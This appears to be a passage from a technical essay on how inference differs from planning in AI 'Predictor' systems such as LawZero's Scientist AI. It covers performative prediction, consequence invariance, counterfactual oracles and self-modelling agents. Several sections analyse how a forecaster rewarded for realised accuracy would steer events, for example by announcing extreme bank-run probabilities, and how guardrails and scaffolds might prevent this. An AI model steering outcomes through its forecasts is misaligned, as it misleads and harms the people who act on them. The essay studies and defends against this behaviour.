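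They also built a problem to show why a fixed sequence of actions can be a poor plan. The system moves among six locations and earns a reward only if it is at the goal on the last step. It can jump anywhere, but the right jump depends on its location at the time, which it can't know in advance. It can also turn down a dial until almost any jump leads to the goal, but this reduces the reward from 1 to 0.33. Value belief propagation left the dial alone, waited and jumped to the goal on the last step, for a reward of 1. An idealized planner based on marginal MAP used its first five actions to turn the dial down and earned 0.33, even though it recalculated its plan at every step. Perfect MAP inference averaged about 0.13. We can infer little about ordinary tasks from the size of these gaps, since the team notes that it could make the gap between the first two planners as large as it liked by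 adding states and time steps.

The third test used six types of problem from a 2011 planning competition, with ten instances of each and 30 simulations per instance. On the four types with very little randomness, the new method was competitive with the best existing ones. The other two types were a version of the Game of Life and a problem about keeping computers running, with randomness of 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. On these, the new method had a clear advantage over the marginal MAP planner.

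These experiments weren't designed to test AI safety, but they bear on one possible defence of predictors, which is that a system built for inference is bound to plan badly. The results suggest that it may plan badly where chance matters a lot, or where it has to react to events it can't foresee. In a nearly predictable environment, someone who misused a strong inference engine for planning might lose very little performance.

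### Inferring the policy itself

*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) removes the fictitious observation. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of model used above, with states, actions, chance and rewards. The paper treats the policy as the unknown and sets the logarithm of its unnormalized probability equal to its expected reward. A sampler then draws whole policies, and the most probable policy is the one with the highest expected reward.

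Levine's original construction exponentiates the reward of each possible outcome and then averages over chance, whereas Tolpin averages first and then exponentiates. Tolpin's order gives the lottery a weight of exp(0.6) and the sure payment a weight of exp(1), so the lottery's probability is 0.40, the same as with frozen dynamics.

The two approaches can give different results. In one of Tolpin's examples, a system can either collect a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and receive nothing, in which case it has a one-half chance of facing the same choice again. The system chooses to collect the reward with probability 0.73 when it samples a policy, and 0.55 under the entropy-based method. A system that samples a policy sticks to it, so if it waits once, it will wait every time. The entropy-based method makes a new random choice on each visit and gives credit for the additional randomness, which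 makes waiting more attractive.

The method doesn't correct the S1 example, though. If each deterministic policy specifies a first move and a follow-up for both states, there are 200 policies. Of the 100 that go to S1, ten earn 2 and ninety earn nothing, while all 100 that go to S2 earn 1. If all policies have equal prior weight, those that choose S1 again receive 0.38 of the total weight. Tolpin might not consider this a mistake, since he interprets the spread as uncertainty about the agent's preferences, and a small difference in reward as a weak preference.

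| Method | Probability of moving to S1 | Probability of entering the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on success | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Most probable trajectory (MAP) | 1 | 1 |
| Planning formula with λ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning formula with λ near 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditioning with frozen dynamics | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Sampling from a posterior over policies | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Only the planning formula with λ near 0 yields both choices that maximize expected reward. But sampling policies and freezing the dynamics come close if the rewards are large enough. With every reward multiplied by 5, each method gives S1 a probability of 0.94 and the lottery a probability of 0.12.

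In one of Tolpin's experiments, mistaking luck for skill changed an agent's behaviour. The agent starts beside a swamp worth −5 and near a goal worth +5 in a small grid world, and its moves go in the intended direction only half the time. Tolpin's algorithm compares ten simulated policies at once. When all ten faced the same random events, the resulting policy mostly moved away from the swamp first. When each had its own random events, a risky policy could score well just because its simulation was lucky, and the resulting policy often took the shortest route to the goal, at the risk of slipping into the swamp.

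### One program, four questions

If the same code can explain and plan, the difference between explaining and planning must lie outside the code. Suppose technicians have three possible repairs for the stopped machine, A, B and C. They choose these repairs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the repairs get the machine running with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the same figures as in the example of the three faults. A program that multiplies each repair's two probabilities and normalizes the products will return 0.32, 0.55 and 0.14 for each of the following questions.

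| Question | Evidence | Does the system set the answer? | Averaged or maximized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which fault turned on the warning light? | Observed | No | Averaged |
| The machine is running again. Which repair did the technician make? | Observed | No | Averaged |
| Suppose the machine is running tonight. Which repair will the technician have made? | Stipulated | No | Averaged |
| Suppose the machine is running tonight. Which repair will this system have made? (The system then samples a repair from the answer and carries it out.) | Stipulated | Yes | Averaged |

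Only the question about the system's own repair is planning, and it is a weak kind of planning. Based on the table, one might draw the line in three places.

**Averaging or maximizing.** This is the only one of the three differences that appears in the code, where a planner takes a maximum over actions and marginal inference takes a sum. It is also the least useful for telling planning from inference, because all four questions use the same sum. A search for the most probable fault takes a maximum but plans nothing, and an agent can pursue reward by sampling its actions from a posterior given success, without taking a maximum. Even in the code, the boundary is gradual. Value belief propagation has a setting, ε, that runs from marginal inference at 1 towards planning at 0, and in the S1 example the preferred state changes at about 0.45. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that intermediate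 values correspond to reinforcement learning with a bonus for random behaviour, a standard way of training agents.

**Observed or stipulated evidence.** Gottwald and Braun emphasize that perception conditions on something that has already happened, whereas a naive form of planning conditions on a desired future. In their running example, a farmer can use the same model to infer soil quality from last year's crop and to choose a fertilizer for the next crop.

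The difference affects the calculation as well as the meaning. Suppose one fertilizer gives a record crop 2% of the time, an ordinary crop 8% of the time and otherwise nothing, while another gives a record crop 1% of the time and an ordinary one 99% of the time. If the farmer has seen a record crop and wants to know which fertilizer produced it, the probability that it was the riskier one is two-thirds, assuming both were equally likely beforehand. The rarity of record crops no longer matters, because one has already occurred. Now suppose the farmer is choosing a fertilizer and gives a record crop a weight of 0.9 and an ordinary one a weight of 0.1. Drawing a goal from these weights and conditioning on it gives the riskier fertilizer a probability of 0.61, although it produces no crop 90% of the time. Gottwald and Braun argue that this procedure picks goals by how desirable they are and ignores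 whether they are achievable. A success variable weights each outcome by both its desirability and its probability, which lowers the riskier fertilizer's probability to 0.19.

However, a dividing line based on the source of the evidence needs some refinement. People often stipulate things in harmless questions, such as how far a river would rise if it rained for a week. The question about the technician's repair tonight is also of this kind, and a good answer to it is simply a forecast about a person. Tolpin's method has the opposite problem, because it plans without any evidence of success, real or fictitious.

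A better version of the test is whether the score would change if somebody's wishes changed and the facts stayed the same. A reward function would change, as would Tolpin's density over policies, but the likelihood of a warning light under fault B would not. This version works even when the code is identical, because it depends on where the numbers come from, and it resembles the consequence invariance that Bengio and colleagues require of the Scientist AI's training. The test also applies to systems that do both jobs. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020), a reply to Levine's framework, describes reinforcement learning as the problem of learning to control an unknown system, and accordingly treats it as a combination of control and inference. The learner has to work out how the system responds, which is a matter of fact, and what to do, which depends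 on the reward.

The Predictor can pass the test even if the way people use it does not. A user can put a desired outcome, such as "the machine is running tonight", into the context as easily as an observation, such as a record of a warning light. The Predictor's answer may still be a conditional probability that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. The user brings in their wishes by choosing which success to stipulate and then acting on the answer.

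The four questions differ in whether the system sets the variable it is scoring. The program's report doesn't change the machine's fault, but its output can determine the repair. This distinction separates the planning question from the other three. It also explains why planning is more dangerous, since a score can push the world in some direction only if something makes the high-scoring candidate real.

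The code may not show which variables are actions. According to Gottwald and Braun, a modeller can represent an action either as a parameter to be chosen or as a random variable like any other, and a program that receives it as a random variable can't distinguish a repair from a fault. Without this distinction, Levine's program treated the lottery's result as if the system could influence it. To plan properly, the program needed information about which variables the system controlled. But a short instruction can supply that information, so the need for it isn't much of a barrier to someone who wants a planner.

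The line also depends on what we count as part of the system. A program that only displays "repair B" doesn't determine which repair is made, but if other software carries out its replies, the two together do. The same is true, less reliably, if a technician usually follows the program's advice.

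## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can influence events even when nobody treats it as advice. If a newspaper reports that a bank will probably run out of cash, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The system that made the forecast has then affected whether it comes true, although its only output was a probability. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In one of the paper's examples, a lender charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

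Predictions that change what they predict threaten the distinction between inference and planning, which depended on whether a system sets the variable it is scoring. A Predictor that diagnoses a stopped machine doesn't determine what the fault is, but one that forecasts a bank run may partly determine how probable the run is.

### The most accurate forecast of a bank run

Suppose that announcing a probability *q* of a bank run makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8*q*. Announcing 0.2, for example, makes the true probability 0.26. A forecast is a fixed point if it is still correct after its release, and the only fixed point here is 0.5.

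Suppose a developer scores each forecast by its squared error against the outcome. If *f* is the true probability after the forecast *q* is announced, the expected error is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*f* − *q*)². The first term is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome, and the second is the penalty for misstating its probability.

| Announced | True probability | Remaining uncertainty | Penalty for misstatement | Expected squared error |
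|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The only honest forecast gets the worst score. Announcing 0 understates the probability of a run by ten percentage points, but it also makes the outcome much easier to predict, which affects the score far more. Announcing 1 scores equally well and makes a run 90% likely.

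A search for the report with the best realized accuracy is therefore a search over actions, because each candidate is scored on the situation it would create. The candidates still look like hypotheses, since each is a probability of a run. The system doesn't need to be given a goal concerning banks. If depositors were slightly more nervous, so that the true probability was 0.15 + 0.8*q, the honest forecast would be 0.75, but the best-scoring one would be 1, which raises the probability of a run to 0.95.

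Perdomo and colleagues describe the difference in terms of a model with parameters θ and the distribution of data *D*(θ) that results from deploying it. A performatively optimal model minimizes the performative risk,

PR(θ) = average of loss(*Z*; θ), with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here, changing θ changes both the predictions and the data. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, when those data are held fixed for the comparison. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

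The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even when the influence is weak. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast is then 0.722, and the optimal one is 0.75, although the true probability after announcing 0.75 is only 0.725. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the influence is weak enough. For squared error on a single probability, the two differ by at most twice the slope of the influence. This bound is 0.1 for a slope of 0.05, but 1.6 for the bank's slope of 0.8, which is no restriction on numbers between 0 and 1.

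### Can a better scoring rule restore honesty?

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe, assuming the report can't affect the outcome. Squared error and the logarithmic score used to train language models are both strictly proper. Switching between them doesn't help the bank. Under the logarithmic score, the best reports are about 0.04 and 0.96, but the true probabilities given those reports are 0.13 and 0.87.

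Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the problem is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point that leaves every outcome possible, there is a world in which this is the only fixed point and some other report scores higher. If outcomes depend smoothly on reports, and that dependence is drawn at random under mild conditions, the best report is almost never a fixed point that leaves every outcome possible.

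A small departure from an honest report barely lowers the forecaster's score, because the penalty for misstatement grows with the square of the departure, while the effect on the outcome generally grows in direct proportion to it. The forecaster therefore gains by moving at least slightly in whichever direction makes the world more predictable, unless the effect cancels at the honest report. In the bank example it does cancel at 0.5, because runs and non-runs are symmetrical there, but the score is at a local minimum, so moving in either direction still raises it.

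For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues find scoring rules that keep the best report as close to honest as desired, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the prediction can influence the outcome. These rules penalize errors very unevenly. To keep the bank forecast within one percentage point of the truth, their rule would have to penalize a small error near a probability of two-thirds almost 800 times as heavily as the same error near one half. A network trained on it might learn very little about probabilities near one half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee has a similar defect, and that no proper rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes.

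They also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each, using squared error. On average, the best report was 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The worlds were simple linear ones with no connection to real forecasting problems, so this figure is weak evidence of how large the distortion would be in practice. The simulation does show that the theorem isn't confined to carefully built exceptions.

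### Influence without a goal

Developers usually train a model on past data, deploy it, collect new data and train again, rather than searching over reports for the best realized score. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization when each new model is the best possible fit to the data collected while the previous model was deployed.

In the first bank example, a forecast that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.18, then 0.244, and converges to 0.5, with each round removing a fifth of the remaining distance. The expected squared error rises from 0.10 to 0.25, so the honest forecast that retraining reaches also has the worst score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes another case in which methods for finding stable points converge to a maximizer of the performative risk. This is a drawback for someone who wants low error, but it is evidence that retraining doesn't optimize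 realized accuracy. Each round improves the fit to past outcomes and ignores the effect of the next announcement.

Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable point if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For squared error on one probability, the slope must be below 1. They also describe an outcome that always contradicts the forecast, much as a warning might prompt a rescue. If a forecast of at least 0.5 makes the run impossible and any lower forecast makes it certain, there is no stable point, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a version of retraining with a regularization term that prevents large jumps. Oesterheld and colleagues would not use regularization to elicit probabilities, because a regularized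 scoring rule is no longer proper and rewards misstating probabilities even when forecasts have no influence.

Retraining can have a large effect without optimizing for it, as a different bank example shows. Suppose the true probability of a run is 0.05 if the announced probability is below 0.5, and 0.95 otherwise. Both values are fixed points. A system that first announces 0.49 will observe few runs, retrain to 0.05 and stay there, while one that first announces 0.51 will retrain to 0.95 and stay there. A difference of two percentage points in the first forecast, perhaps due to a network's random initialization, determines whether most such banks survive.

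This procedure doesn't compare a world with runs to a world without them. Changing the higher probability from 0.95 to 0.96 shows how it differs from steering. The expected squared error is then 0.038 at the upper fixed point and 0.048 at the lower one. A search for the best realized score would announce 0.96 wherever it started, but a retrained system that started at 0.49 would still settle at 0.05. The retrained system's influence depends on where it started, not on which outcome would be better by any standard, including its own accuracy.

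Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as a possible safety advantage. Each round of retraining optimizes the forecast with the outcome probabilities taken as given, so the predictions are honest and the choice between fixed points depends on accidents such as initialization. In their model, prediction markets have a similar property. If each trader has only a small weight, none can move the outcome much, and the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

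The system's lack of a goal may be little comfort to depositors, and comparing its forecasts with the outcomes wouldn't reveal its influence. If it announces a 0.95 probability of a run for each of a hundred such banks and about 95 of them suffer runs, its forecasts look well calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can actively shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. A system can therefore be well calibrated after deployment and still have a great deal of influence on what happens.

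### Training that takes no account of effects

LawZero addresses this with consequence invariance, the requirement that training not reward or penalize a Predictor for the effects of deploying its answers, whether those effects have occurred or someone only predicts or desires them. Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to the training objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing between saved versions of the network.

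The rule about saved versions matters because selection alone could reintroduce steering. Suppose a developer has two versions, one that announces 0 for every bank in the first example and one that announces 0.5. After a trial on a thousand banks, the first version will have an average squared error of about 0.10 and the second about 0.25. If the developer keeps the version with the lower error, they will keep the manipulative one, even if neither network received any feedback from the trial.

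Consequence invariance allows predictions about consequences. The Predictor can learn what happens when someone announces that a bank is in trouble, and it must learn such effects to serve as a guardrail. Training may penalize it for predicting those effects differently from the Bayesian posterior, but not for causing effects that somebody dislikes.

Bengio and colleagues treat a released prediction as an intervention, an action imposed on the world from outside. For example, a user can query the probability of a bank run given that the system releases 0.2, written do(release = 0.2). The intervention is allowed to change the Predictor's probabilities for later events but not for earlier ones. Without this restriction, a Predictor might treat its own output as evidence about the bank's existing finances.

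Training must also prevent any learning signal from passing back through the released prediction. One way is to split the objective in two. The first part fits the Predictor's beliefs about causes to the fixed data. The second works out what those beliefs imply about the future while keeping them frozen, so an error in forecasting consequences can't change them. Bengio and colleagues think this is enough to meet their requirement on training signals, but they haven't shown that it meets the formal version of consequence invariance.

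### The formal condition

The formal version swaps possible futures that are equivalent under the prior. Let σ be a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, if someone will toss a fair coin after deployment, and heads and tails play interchangeable roles, σ can swap them along with everything they cause.

A Predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if

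*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

for every such σ and every query whose rearranged version the Predictor can also receive. Let σ*Q* be the Predictor that answers each query as *Q* would answer its rearranged version. The objective *J* is invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*), and the training process is invariant if a step from *Q* to *Q*′ is exactly as likely as a step from σ*Q* to σ*Q*′. An objective that gave better marks to Predictors whose answers led to heads would fail, because exchanging heads and tails would change the marks.

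The proof that the posterior meets the condition takes one line. If *D* is the training data,

*P*(σ*y* | σ*x*, *D*) = *P*(σ*y*, σ*x*, *D*) / *P*(σ*x*, *D*) = *P*(*y*, *x*, *D*) / *P*(*x*, *D*) = *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*).

The middle step holds because σ preserves prior probabilities and leaves *D* unchanged, since the data belong to the past. The training target therefore doesn't favor one future over another that the prior treats alike. Satisfying the condition doesn't show that a Predictor is accurate, since one that gives the same answer to everything also satisfies it. Developers also can't expect a half-trained network to satisfy it, because the network's errors will generally be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the condition on the training process and the objective, not on every Predictor produced during training.

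Their main example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The released forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range fulfils itself, so requiring only accuracy would let a Predictor push the number toward any value. Consequence invariance removes much of this freedom. Since left and right are mirror images, any push to the right at +3 requires an equal push to the left at −3, and there can be no push at 0. A Predictor that satisfies the condition can't drive the number to +5 from both −3 and +3, because it would have to push right at both.

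But it can drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point this out and give a variant in which the positions form a circle and a random shift after deployment makes them all equivalent, so no position can be a target. They note that the protection depends on how many symmetries the permitted queries can express, but they do not analyse this.

These limits matter for the bank because a run and its absence are not mirror images in any realistic model. Employment, politics and much else would differ between them. Bengio and colleagues handle such cases by rearranging the underlying random events, which are equally probable at the finest level of detail. They argue that an objective that rewarded the absence of runs would still break the symmetry at that level. But the rearranged version of "there will be a run" may be a combination of coincidences too complex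 to state in a query of reasonable length, and the condition on the Predictor's answers then doesn't cover it. For ordinary events, most of the protection comes from the requirement that training must not reward effects. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between that requirement and the formal condition to future work, and their later safety bound also assumes that training doesn't favour dangerous Predictors by accident.

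### Asking about worlds the forecast can't affect

An older proposal removes the influence instead of modelling it. Fornasiere and colleagues trace their approach to work by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the usual remedy for performative prediction in that literature is to have the oracle predict counterfactual worlds that it can't influence. Such a counterfactual oracle would estimate how likely a bank run would be if nobody read its answer. A developer could train it by withholding some forecasts at random and scoring only those. The oracle could then not improve its score by changing the outcome, because nobody would read the forecasts that are scored.

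The obvious objection is that people do read the other answers. Suppose a bank run has a probability of 0.3 without a forecast. If the oracle announces 0.3, the true probability becomes 0.34 in the first bank example. In the example with a threshold at 0.5, it becomes 0.05, so the forecast is six times too high. A system that leaves out its own influence makes its worst errors on the questions where its answers get the most attention.

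The Scientist AI asks a different counterfactual question. Fornasiere and colleagues propose training the estimator on queries about what would happen if it gave a particular answer *q*, whatever answer it would really give, for many values of *q*. For the first bank, correct replies would trace out the line 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The query already specifies the announcement, so the estimator can't improve its score by choosing a convenient one. The scaffold can then look for a forecast that satisfies

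*q* = *Q*(run | do(release = *q*)),

which gives 0.5. This is the reply of Bengio and colleagues to the worry about accuracy. The Predictor takes its influence into account, and the posterior is well defined for each possible announcement, so the problem of fixed points arises only when the scaffold decides what to release.

The reply works if the Predictor can estimate the line, and Fornasiere and colleagues call accurately evaluating such counterfactuals an open problem. Past records may contain few cases where anyone announced an unusual probability. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial opportunities for performative prediction and adding the results to the training data. This would teach a Predictor that predictions can affect outcomes, but it's unclear how well what it learns in toy settings would apply to depositors' reactions.

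Some questions have no accurate forecast. If any forecast of at least 0.5 prevents the run and any lower one ensures it, even a Predictor with an exact model of this rule cannot forecast correctly. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to release the forecast that comes closest to matching the probability that results from it. Here that is 0.5, which makes the true probability 0. The scaffold could also decline to answer, which seems better for a question like this.

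### Data from earlier forecasts

Another objection is that a training process that excludes feedback within each run may still allow it across several runs. After deployment, the Predictor's answers affect the world, and new records of that world enter the next training set.

Bengio and colleagues reply that each run uses a fixed dataset, so no run rewards a Predictor for manipulating data that developers will collect later. They allow later observations into a larger dataset for a subsequent run, but only as ordinary records with their sources attached. The reply is sound as far as it concerns incentives, because a Predictor trained on this year's data gains nothing in training from what it causes next year.

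It doesn't eliminate one Predictor's influence on the next. If each new Predictor ignored its predecessor's influence, the sequence would amount to repeated retraining and could lock in whichever fixed point it reached first. The interventional queries help because a record that few bank runs followed a release of 0.05 is evidence about the effect of releasing 0.05. But such records cover only the announcements the system has made. If it has spent years announcing 0.05 for banks with a threshold at 0.5, the data might contain no sign that a forecast of 0.6 would cause a run.

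Human choices between runs are harder to control. Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors. An organization that followed this rule strictly couldn't select designs for their forecasting accuracy in use, although people normally judge forecasters this way. Judging designs on questions whose answers forecasts can't affect, such as the results of completed but unpublished experiments, would avoid the problem. Where forecasts can affect the outcome, as with banks, elections and markets, choosing designs by their track record would favour those that make the world easier to predict.

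### Who chooses between fixed points?

When several forecasts would each prove correct, we can't choose between them by accuracy. For the bank with the threshold, someone or something has to choose whether to release 0.05 or 0.95, and the choice largely determines whether there is a run. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the scaffold, which must use explicit, audited criteria. These can include measures computed from the fixed training data and the Predictor's estimates of harm, so the scaffold may choose the fixed point with the lower probability of a harmful event.

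The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases a forecast with the log-odds if it stays silent, and it blocks the release if the increase reaches a set threshold. Suppose the harmful event is a run, which has a probability of 0.3 without a forecast. Releasing a forecast of 0.95 would raise the log-odds by 3.8, while releasing 0.05 would lower them, so any threshold below 3.8 would block the first and allow the second. In the original example, the only consistent forecast is 0.5, which raises the log-odds by 0.85. A guardrail with a threshold below 0.85 would withhold that forecast even though it is honest and correct.

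This is selecting an action for its consequences, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. They say the agency is in code that people can read, not in the Predictor's learned weights. That is a real advantage when there is an agreed harm to avoid. It helps less if, say, two technical standards are competing and investors will back whichever one the system predicts will win. Neither result is harmful, but the scaffold's tie-breaking rule would pick the winner, and auditing could make that rule public without making the choice neutral.

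Some natural-looking criteria would also undo the work done in training. In the modified threshold example, a scaffold that released the fixed point with the lowest expected error would choose 0.96 over 0.05, because runs are slightly easier to predict there, and would therefore cause a run. Bengio and colleagues' examples of acceptable criteria do not include accuracy after release. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest the more cautious policy of using a model that reports fixed points only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. A developer would need to know a lot about people's reactions to recognize those cases in advance.

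Staying silent is often the safest option, but it can also affect the outcome. If depositors learn that the system withholds forecasts only for banks in danger, a refusal to answer could start a run. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice, and say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

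## Predictors that model themselves

A Predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers needs some knowledge of itself. Fornasiere and colleagues describe three pillars of agency (intelligence, affordances and goals), and a self-model is not one of them. On their account, self-knowledge would presumably fall under intelligence, and a system could have plenty of it while having few affordances and no goals. Self-knowledge may still look like a step towards agency because people consider their own future actions when they plan.

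The term "self-model" covers several things. The simplest is a set of facts that a system stores about itself. The program that diagnoses the stopped machine might store the facts that it runs on a particular computer and makes more mistakes on older machines. Another program could store the same facts about it.

A system may also predict its own outputs, for instance that it will say "B" when it receives a certain log. This prediction also has a right answer, which an outside observer could find by studying the program.

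A system that treats its output as open to choice considers saying "A", "B" or "C", works out what would follow from each, and says whichever has the best result. It scores candidate outputs by their consequences, whereas a system that predicts its own outputs scores them by how well they match what it will say.

A Predictor that can compute what would happen after every possible release, such as 0.2, can already do most of the computation that planning requires. It lacks only a preference among the results and a rule for acting on that preference.

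### Mistaking an output for testimony

A self-model can be necessary just to avoid errors. Sequence models predict each item in a series from the items before it, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a mistake they can make when they generate some of those items themselves.

Suppose the program learned from the records of an expert technician who names the true fault 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. After seeing the warning light, the program gives B a probability of 0.55. It then continues the record by writing "The fault is B", and reads this back as the expert's testimony. Bayes' rule gives

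0.55 × 0.8 / (0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.1) = 0.91.

The program's estimate of the chance that a restart causes damage has dropped from 0.46 to 0.25, even though nobody has examined the machine. That drop might be enough for someone to go ahead with the restart. If the program wrote the sentence again and counted it as independent evidence, its probability for B would reach 0.99. If it had happened to write "A" instead, it would have given A a probability of 0.79.

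The program should treat its own output as an intervention. Let θ be the hidden fault, *a* the output and *o* whatever the program observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

*P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*a* | θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

*P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*).

The intervention removes *P*(*a* | θ), the probability that the expert would have said this if the fault were θ, from the update. The expert's statement was evidence because the expert knew something about the fault, but the program's statement adds no information beyond what the program had already used, so B stays at 0.55. The program can still learn about the fault from the effects of its output, for example if a technician reads it, replaces the part and the machine starts.

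Ortega and colleagues use an even simpler case, in which one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. When the model has to choose without this information, it picks a box at random and then assigns probability 1 to the prize being inside, although the true probability is one half.

The correct update depends on the causal structure. If choosing a box determined where the prize went, certainty would be justified. The two updates also agree when the model can observe the otherwise hidden fact, so a system might do well in tests with rich observations and fail where something important is hidden. According to Ortega and colleagues, training can teach a model either update, using factual error signals for conditioning and counterfactual ones for intervening.

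This error can occur many times in iterative inference, because each step takes earlier steps as input. In the Scientist AI, the Explainer may propose "the cause is B", but the Predictor is supposed to judge the proposal without counting it as evidence. A system that counted its own proposals as evidence would grow more confident with every step, whether or not they were true.

The mistake involves no preference, since the program didn't output "B" to bring anything about. To correct it, the program needs a label that separates its own outputs from people's statements. Bennett's *No Selves, No Consciousness* calls a system that tags interventions and observations this way a first-order self. A planner needs similar information to tell which variables it controls, but an honest predictor needs the label too, so the label is poor evidence of agency.

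### Predictors embedded in their world

A system's own action is sometimes evidence about something else. Suppose two identical copies of the diagnostic program receive the same log and always output the most probable fault. If one outputs "B", the other will too. The first copy's output is therefore evidence about the second's, although it adds no information about the machine that was not already in the log.

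Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build a theory of agents around such connections. A standard Bayesian agent has beliefs about an environment and treats its own policy as something separate. Their embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. The average over these universes, ρ, has two parts. With *h* for the history so far, *a* for the next action and *e* for what the agent observes next, they are

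- the self-model, ρ(*a* | *h*), which predicts the agent's own next action
- the environment model, ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*), which predicts what it will observe after that action.

The agent updates its beliefs about universes after its own actions as well as its observations. An action can therefore change the agent's predictions both by causing something and by indicating which universe the agent is in.

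The second route matters when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the agent treats its choice as an intervention and gives its copy a probability *p* of cooperating, it expects 3*p* from cooperating and 1 + 4*p* from defecting, so it always defects. If it treats its choice as evidence that the copy will do the same, it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. With these payoffs, it would also cooperate with an imperfect copy if the probability of their choices matching were above five-sevenths whichever choice it made.

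Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential approach partly because it makes such cooperation possible. They add that it fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. The apparent conflict with Ortega and colleagues comes from a factual difference between the two cases. The copies' choices are correlated because the same computation produces both, whereas the program's guess has no such link to the fault. A good predictor would have to treat one copy's choice as evidence about the other's, but not treat the program's guess as evidence about the fault. Always treating an output as an intervention rules out both inferences, which could lead to errors if many copies of a Predictor were in use. A forecast of what follows from one copy's announcement would miss that the other copies are probably announcing the same thing.

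Choice enters the theory when Meulemans and colleagues turn ρ into an agent. They replace the self-model with a policy π, then pick the π that leads to the most reward according to the environment model. The resulting agent, which they call an embedded best response, ignores its self-model when it plans. Its self-predictions still converge to what it actually does if its beliefs give some weight to the true universe.

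Choosing by conditional probabilities also requires a "grain of uncertainty" about one's own behaviour. The mixture must give every possible action a nonzero probability, because it has no defined prediction of what would follow from an action with probability zero.

Meulemans and colleagues also describe an agent that needs less computation and does use its self-model. It compares only the options for its next action and uses the self-model to predict its later actions. The self-model learns from the improved choices and so comes to predict further improvement. Self-prediction makes the planning more efficient, but the planning still comes from the step that takes the action with the highest expected reward. Without that step and the reward, ρ is just a predictor whose predictions include itself.

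### Revising beliefs or changing the world

Active inference, a neuroscience theory that builds on Karl Friston's work, is harder to classify. It describes perception and action as ways of minimizing the same quantity, variational free energy, which is the bound L(*q*) from variational inference with the sign reversed. In the warning light example, a purely perceptual system can lower the free energy to 1.51, its value at the posterior.

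Now suppose the system can also cut the wire to the light. Its model gave the light a 0.78 probability of being off, so the surprisal of an unlit light is only −log 0.78, or about 0.25. Cutting the wire therefore reduces free energy far more than further inference about the fault could. The model is accurate and includes no preference for darkness. The system steers because it now minimizes free energy over an action that changes the evidence.

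Critics of active inference argue that a creature that only minimized prediction error should apparently seek out a dark, quiet room and stay there, which is known as the dark room problem. A forecaster that announces 0 or 1 to make bank runs easier to predict has the same incentive.

One reply is that living things have stubborn, optimistic expectations, such as having a full stomach, and act to make them true. Consider a system that expects a room to be at 21°C while its thermometer reads 17°C. Leaving out constants, its free energy is

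*F* = (17 − μ)²/2 + (μ − 21)²/(2*v*),

where μ is its estimate of the temperature and *v* is the variance of its expectation. A small *v* means a stubborn expectation. The variance of the thermometer reading is 1.

| Variance of the expectation | Best estimate of the temperature | Free energy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.04°C | 0.08 |
| 1 | 19.00°C | 4.00 |
| 0.01 | 20.96°C | 7.92 |

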